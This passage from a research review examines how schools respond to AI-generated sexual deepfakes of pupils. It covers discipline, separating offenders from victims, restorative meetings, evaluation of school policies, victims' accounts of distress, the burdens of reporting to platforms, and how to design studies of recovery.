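In interviews, staff and other professionals disagreed about punishment. Some of Pfefferkorn's interviewees favoured counselling, education or a change of school, while others rejected the idea that the pupils responsible were just children making bad decisions. They disagreed partly about whether removing a pupil is meant to deter others or to protect the girl in the images.

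School discipline has some advantages over the courts as a deterrent, because it can follow within days and applies to pupils too young for criminal punishment. However, research on deterrence suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than the penalty. Expelling one boy and missing four others would probably deter less than catching all five and suspending each for a week. Severe penalties may even lower the chance of being caught, since pupils may hesitate to report a friend if they expect the school to expel him.

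Strict schools do not seem to deter crime in general. In *The School to Prison Pipeline*, Bacher-Hicks, Billings and Deming (2019) studied a North Carolina district that redrew its school boundaries, which sent similar children to schools that disciplined pupils differently. Pupils assigned to a school whose suspension rate was one standard deviation higher were 15 to 20 percent more likely to be arrested and imprisoned as adults. This fits what Cauffman and colleagues found about boys whom officials formally processed after a first arrest. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues measured the effect of attending a strict school, where most suspensions were for ordinary misbehaviour, so a single suspension for making a sexual image might have a different effect.

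Protecting the victim is the better argument for removal. A girl who has to sit near a boy who made a sexual picture of her is still being harmed, even if he never makes another. The success of the building measures in Shifting Boundaries, which included orders to keep pupils apart, suggests that separation can help without expulsion.

Whether a school can separate a boy from his victims depends mainly on how many there are. It can change his timetable to keep him away from one girl, or perhaps from three, as in the South Korean case. With 16 victims, as in Beverly Hills, he would still share a class or a corridor with some of them, and with 59, as in Pennsylvania, no timetable would work. A boy with many victims has usually also acted repeatedly, which tends to strengthen the moral case for removing him as well as the practical one.

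Removing the boy from the school gives limited protection, because he keeps his phone and his friends, and pupils who received the picture stay. A transfer also moves the risk to new classmates unless the new school knows why he came and someone works with him on his behaviour. A few American states now require counselling or an educational programme for young or first-time offenders, which could continue at whichever school he attends.

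Restorative meetings are meant to make the offender face what he did and repair some of the damage. One of the Illinois principals holds "reentry meetings", in which a suspended pupil and those he affected talk before sharing a classroom again. The Scientific American essay recommends a similar discussion circle instead of prosecution or expulsion.

The best trials of restorative practice concern general school discipline. In *Can Restorative Practices Improve School Climate and Curb Suspensions?*, Augustine and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 44 Pittsburgh schools to adopt restorative practices or continue as usual. Suspensions fell further in the restorative schools and teachers thought the climate improved, but test results in grades 6 to 8 got worse and arrests did not fall. Bonell and colleagues (2018) tested Learning Together, a programme that combined restorative practice with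 lessons and a joint committee of staff and pupils, in a trial of 40 English secondary schools. After three years, pupils reported slightly less bullying but no less aggression.

Neither trial tested meetings between a girl and a boy who had made a sexual image of her. After an ordinary quarrel both pupils may owe an apology, but here only the boy does. A girl who agrees to a meeting because the principal suggested it may find it one more thing to endure. A meeting can be worthwhile if she asks for one, but the school should not make it a condition of anyone's return or a replacement for separation.

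On this evidence, a school should move the accused boy on the day of the report, as a precaution and before deciding on any punishment. Suspension gives it time to find out who has the pictures. Expulsion or transfer makes sense when there are many victims, when the boy continues after being caught, or when he has sold images or threatened anyone with them. A school should also decide in advance how to respond if a victim hits back. It need not excuse the blow, but it should consider what provoked it and whether staff had already failed to act.

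### Comparing schools with and without a policy

The direct way to test a policy would be to compare schools that have one with schools that do not. The nearest comparison in the staff surveys is between schools that have had incidents and schools that have not. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* quotes the Center for Democracy & Technology's finding that those with incidents were more likely to take action, and that their teachers, students and parents were better prepared. This suggests that many schools prepare only after the first girl has been harmed, and several of Pfefferkorn's interviewees said the same about lessons on online exploitation.

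Comparing schools with and without a policy can mislead if some schools wrote theirs after a case. Suppose that 10 of 100 schools had a case last year, and that 8 of those 10 then wrote a policy, as did 8 of the other 90. Half of the 16 schools with a policy would have had a case, against 2 of the 84 without one. A researcher who ignored the order of events would conclude that policies make cases 21 times as likely.

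Illinois offers a better opportunity because its deadline applied to every school, whether or not it had had a case. Comparing schools within the state would still be difficult, since some had updated their rules before the law required it and others kept their old wording. Comparing Illinois pupils with those in a neighbouring state, before and after the deadline, would avoid this problem if the surveys were large enough.

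Researchers could measure how many hours passed between the first report and the first step to protect the victim, whether staff told the police, whose timetable changed, and whether the victim was still at the school six months later. This would be more useful than counting cases, since a good policy should lead more pupils to report. Schools could record all of this without naming a child, which would avoid most of the privacy problem that Pfefferkorn met. A state that required every school to submit these records would also learn about the cases that schools handled well, which newspapers seldom cover.

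## What victims say made the harm better or worse

The best evidence on how victims felt and what helped them comes from interviews, nearly all with adults. People depicted in fakes describe much the same distress as people whose real pictures were shared, and some also dread having to prove that the picture is fake. They often say that slow, automated or suspicious responses made things worse. Nobody seems to have measured whether victims recover better after one response than after another.

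### Distress, withdrawal and the fear of a return

*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 Australian adults depicted in sexual fakes. The interviews appear to be the same ones used in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The victims described anxiety, depression and shame, and one drank heavily. Some stopped posting photographs or left group chats, and one found it hard to be in a room with other people. One woman feared that an employer might find the picture in 20 years' time. Another found that her manager had followed a fake account in her name, thinking it was her second job.

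Older research on real images describes very similar harm. McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people for *It's Torture for the Soul* (2021), before nudify tools were common. They described a "social rupture", a break in victims' relationships and sense of themselves, and the "constancy" of abuse that can resume whenever a copy turns up. Culture Reframed, which campaigns against pornography's effects on young people, summarises a 2025 review in which some victims moved home and many were sexually harassed further as a direct result.

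Evidence on missed school is much thinner. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* describes an Iowa student, one of about 50 targeted by boys, who began attending school online because the boys' glances in the hallways disturbed her so much. How often this happens is unknown. Teenagers who have not been depicted are also afraid. Two-thirds of those in Common Sense Media's survey worried about being depicted, and many of those who worried had made their accounts private or posted fewer photographs.

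Some victims are not badly hurt. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, mostly about real images. About 200 victims wrote that the abuse had not affected them, often because nobody had shared the picture. The survey did not list that answer as an option, so the true number was probably higher. Men and women were victims equally often, but women were about 1.7 times as likely to report harm to their mental health. Interview studies rarely include people who were little affected, because they have less reason to volunteer.

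### When everyone knows the picture is fake

In Internet Matters' *The new face of digital abuse* (2024), a British survey, 55 percent of teenagers thought a fake nude of themselves would be worse than a real one, and 12 percent disagreed. One reason was that family, teachers or friends might believe it was real. Others were that the victim might not know the picture existed or who had made it, and that the maker could show her doing anything.

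Only the first of these fears goes away when everybody knows the images are fake. A 16-year-old girl told Thorn that "all feelings of panic and fear are gone" once people know, though she still thought it would be a little stressful. She was imagining the situation, as were the teenagers in the British survey. The Iowa student's experience suggests that distress can remain, since the boys who made the pictures knew they were fake and she still could not bear to be looked at.

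Convincing everyone that an image is fake may also be impossible. Flynn and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept relying on deepfakes after being told they were fabricated. Several of their interviewees asked how anyone could prove that an image was fake. One did not want to explain to a male police officer that the body was not hers, and the man who sent her the pictures had insisted that it was. This burden of proof is the clearest difference from abuse with real images, but Flynn and colleagues compared their interviews with earlier research, not with a matched group of people whose real pictures had been shared. They also did not compare victims whose acquaintances believed the picture with those whose acquaintances did not.

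A school may relieve some of the harm by telling pupils that a picture is fake, if the girl pictured wants it to. The announcement will also make more people aware that the picture exists, and it does nothing about the humiliation of classmates having looked.

### Whom victims tell

In Thorn's 2024 survey, 84 percent of the 82 young people who knew of a fake of themselves "sought support", but this included blocking the person responsible, which was the most common step. Only 57 percent told anyone offline, such as a parent, friend, school or police officer. Blocking may stop a stranger's messages, but it does little when the person responsible is a classmate.

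Young people who had not been depicted expected to be much more open than victims were. The table compares what they thought they would do with what victims did.

| Response | Victims, compared with what others expected to do |
|---|---|
| Told a parent or trusted adult | 34% against 62% |
| Reported to the police | 32 points lower |
| Reported to the platform | 22 points lower |
| Ignored it | 12 points higher |
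| Confided in online friends | 8 points higher |

Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 48 percent of victims told a parent or trusted relative, while 72 percent of non-victims expected that they would. Some of the gap may arise because some victims thought their case was too mild to report, while non-victims were probably imagining a serious one. Still, a school that relies on pupils coming forward because they say they would will miss many cases.

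Preteens seem to be growing more reluctant to ask for help in person. Thorn's yearly survey, which covers sexual messages and requests for nudes more than fakes, found that since 2020 children aged 9 to 12 have turned more to online tools and less to people, while more teenagers have asked someone for help. In 2025 more preteens than before told nobody. The trend is uncertain because only about 60 of the roughly 350 preteens surveyed had had such an experience. Across all ages, one in five told no one, and 15 percent asked an AI tool for advice.

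Shame is a large part of why victims don't come forward. Thorn's report says in one place that 22 percent of minors blame a person whose nudes leaked, and in another that one in three do. A fake should attract less blame because the girl never took a nude, but *False Images, Real Harm* (Gallagher, 2025) says a child may still stay silent for fear that adults will believe the picture. Researchers cited by the technology news site The Decoder also worry that tougher penalties could keep pupils from reporting a friend. *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) adds that children fear losing their phones, and with them contact with friends they need. It also describes a Brazilian survey of 679 people, mostly aged 16 to 21, in which 19 percent thought their school would know how to respond. The sample was not representative, and the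 survey measured pupils' trust in their schools, not the schools' quality.

Helpline figures include only the children who get past these barriers. Britain's Report Remove received 420 reports of suspected faked or altered imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to Children of the Digital Age. The monthly rate roughly doubled, but the published totals don't show why, or what happened to the children afterwards.

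### What it takes to report to a platform

For *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting systems of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search as an adult victim would, between February and May 2026. Most of the apps had users choose a single category of complaint, though a fake often comes with threats, harassment or a false account. Snapchat asked people to report twice, in the app and on a web form. Its closest category was for leaked nudes, which does not fit a fake image of a girl who never took one.

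None of the seven platforms gave a clear date for a decision or a way to ask questions afterwards. TikTok and X hid the reported post from the person who reported it but left it visible to everyone else. X listed no outside support services. The walkthrough ended around the time the 48-hour duty began, so some of this may have changed. The researchers were also not reporting a picture of themselves in a crisis.

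Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 American adults who had used reporting systems for intimate images, five of them as minors. Most of the accounts concern real images rather than AI-generated ones. One person had to find the stolen pictures, send screenshots to Google and repeat the process for each new upload, completing the form four to six times. Another searched online for the reporting category most likely to get an answer. A third said a picture had been up for two weeks by the time the site acted, and that there was "no coming back from that".

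Victims who reported could also be punished. A girl reported a man on Discord who had offered to pay her for sexual images, and server moderators banned her for endangering herself. When she later reported to Reddit, she left out part of the story because she feared another ban.

Other ways of seeking help disappointed people too. Qiwei and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 30 percent of adults who had gone to the police about intimate images found it helpful. SVPA, an American group that works to prevent sexual violence, says every survivor in its study who formally reported online abuse found the experience overwhelmingly negative. In the ten-country survey, 31 percent of victims had told nobody, 39 percent had reported to the police, a platform or another body, and 14 percent had only confided in someone. The rest preferred not to say. Victims rated every action listed in that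 survey unhelpful more often than helpful.

### What seemed to help

In the few good experiences these studies describe, another person took over some of the work. Qiwei and colleagues' interviewees who had lawyers were relieved to hand over the reporting, and platforms answered lawyers more readily. But only a few had lawyers, and even with one, a woman waited almost seven weeks to learn who had been sending her pictures to people she knew. Another participant persuaded friends to report an impersonation account every day until it came down. The girl whom Discord's moderators had banned got the quickest help from a teenager who ran her server and removed the man within hours.

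Speed may also have mattered. Three of the five participants who were minors at the time could stop reporting within a day, while all the adults who gave a time needed months or years. Those three cases date from 2011 to 2018, and the pictures may not have spread far. Some copies may also have remained after the participants stopped reporting.

Victims want more than the removal of the picture. When Umbach and colleagues asked people why they had reported, 36 percent wanted the picture taken down, 33 percent wanted the person responsible punished, 27 percent wanted emotional support and 20 percent wanted someone to recognise what had happened. People could choose several reasons, and some of the pictures were never online. A platform that deletes a post and sends an automated message meets only the first of these wishes. Several of Qiwei and colleagues' participants found it healing just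 to read a draft of the paper, because it showed them that others had gone through the same thing.

Gallagher recommends that an adult thank the child for asking, make clear that someone else did wrong, and plan the next steps with her. This approach is free and fits what victims say, but none of these studies tested it.

### Why more help can look harmful

The closest research on how responses affect recovery concerns sexual assault. Psychologists use the term "institutional betrayal" for the harm that a school, employer or other institution adds by ignoring, doubting or punishing a victim. Qiwei and colleagues cite studies in which victims treated this way had worse mental and physical health than the assault alone would explain. They used a 12-item questionnaire on institutional betrayal to sort their own interviews, but the participants did not fill it in, so there are no scores to compare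 with distress.

Even with such scores, comparing victims who got help with those who didn't could mislead, because the worst cases get the most help. Suppose 100 girls are depicted in fakes. Without counselling, 50 mild cases would score 3 on a ten-point distress scale and 50 severe cases would score 8. Counselling lowers a girl's score by 2, and 10 of the mild cases and 40 of the severe ones get it. The counselled girls would then average 5 and the others 4, even though counselling reduced the distress of every girl who got it.

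| | Counselled | Not counselled |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 10 girls, score 1 | 40 girls, score 3 |
| Severe cases | 40 girls, score 6 | 10 girls, score 8 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

Counselling helped every girl who had it, yet the counselled girls look worse off because counselling tends to follow the worst cases. The same problem affects police involvement, suspensions and transfers. It may partly explain why victims in the ten-country survey rated every action poorly.

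Telling a parent can look more helpful than it is, because a girl who is close to her parents is more likely to tell them and might have recovered faster anyway. Someone who is still distressed may also remember an ordinary response as a cold one.

### What a study of recovery should record

Researchers would need to measure how bad a case was before anybody responded, and then follow the victim for at least a year.

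| What to record | How |
|---|---|
| Severity at the start | How many people saw the picture, whether they believed it, whether the maker is a classmate, earlier mental health |
| The response | Who was told and when, whether they believed her, what they did, how often she had to view or describe the picture |
| Distress | A standard questionnaire at the first report and after 1, 6 and 12 months |
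| Schooling | Absences and changes of school, from records, compared with the year before |
| Safety and daily life | Contact with the maker, further harassment, whether she has left apps, teams or friendships |
| The picture | Whether it reappeared, and whether she still searches for it |

A helpline could go further and test a response directly. If it had too few caseworkers to take over every child's reporting, it could draw lots for the places and give everyone else its usual help. With the same statistical standards as before, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in distress would take

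n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

children in each group, or 350 altogether. At its 2026 rate, Report Remove would receive about 840 reports of suspected fakes in a year, so it could find enough children if just over two in five reports led to one who took part and stayed in the study. Every child would still get the usual help with removal, and anyone at immediate risk should get a caseworker without a draw.
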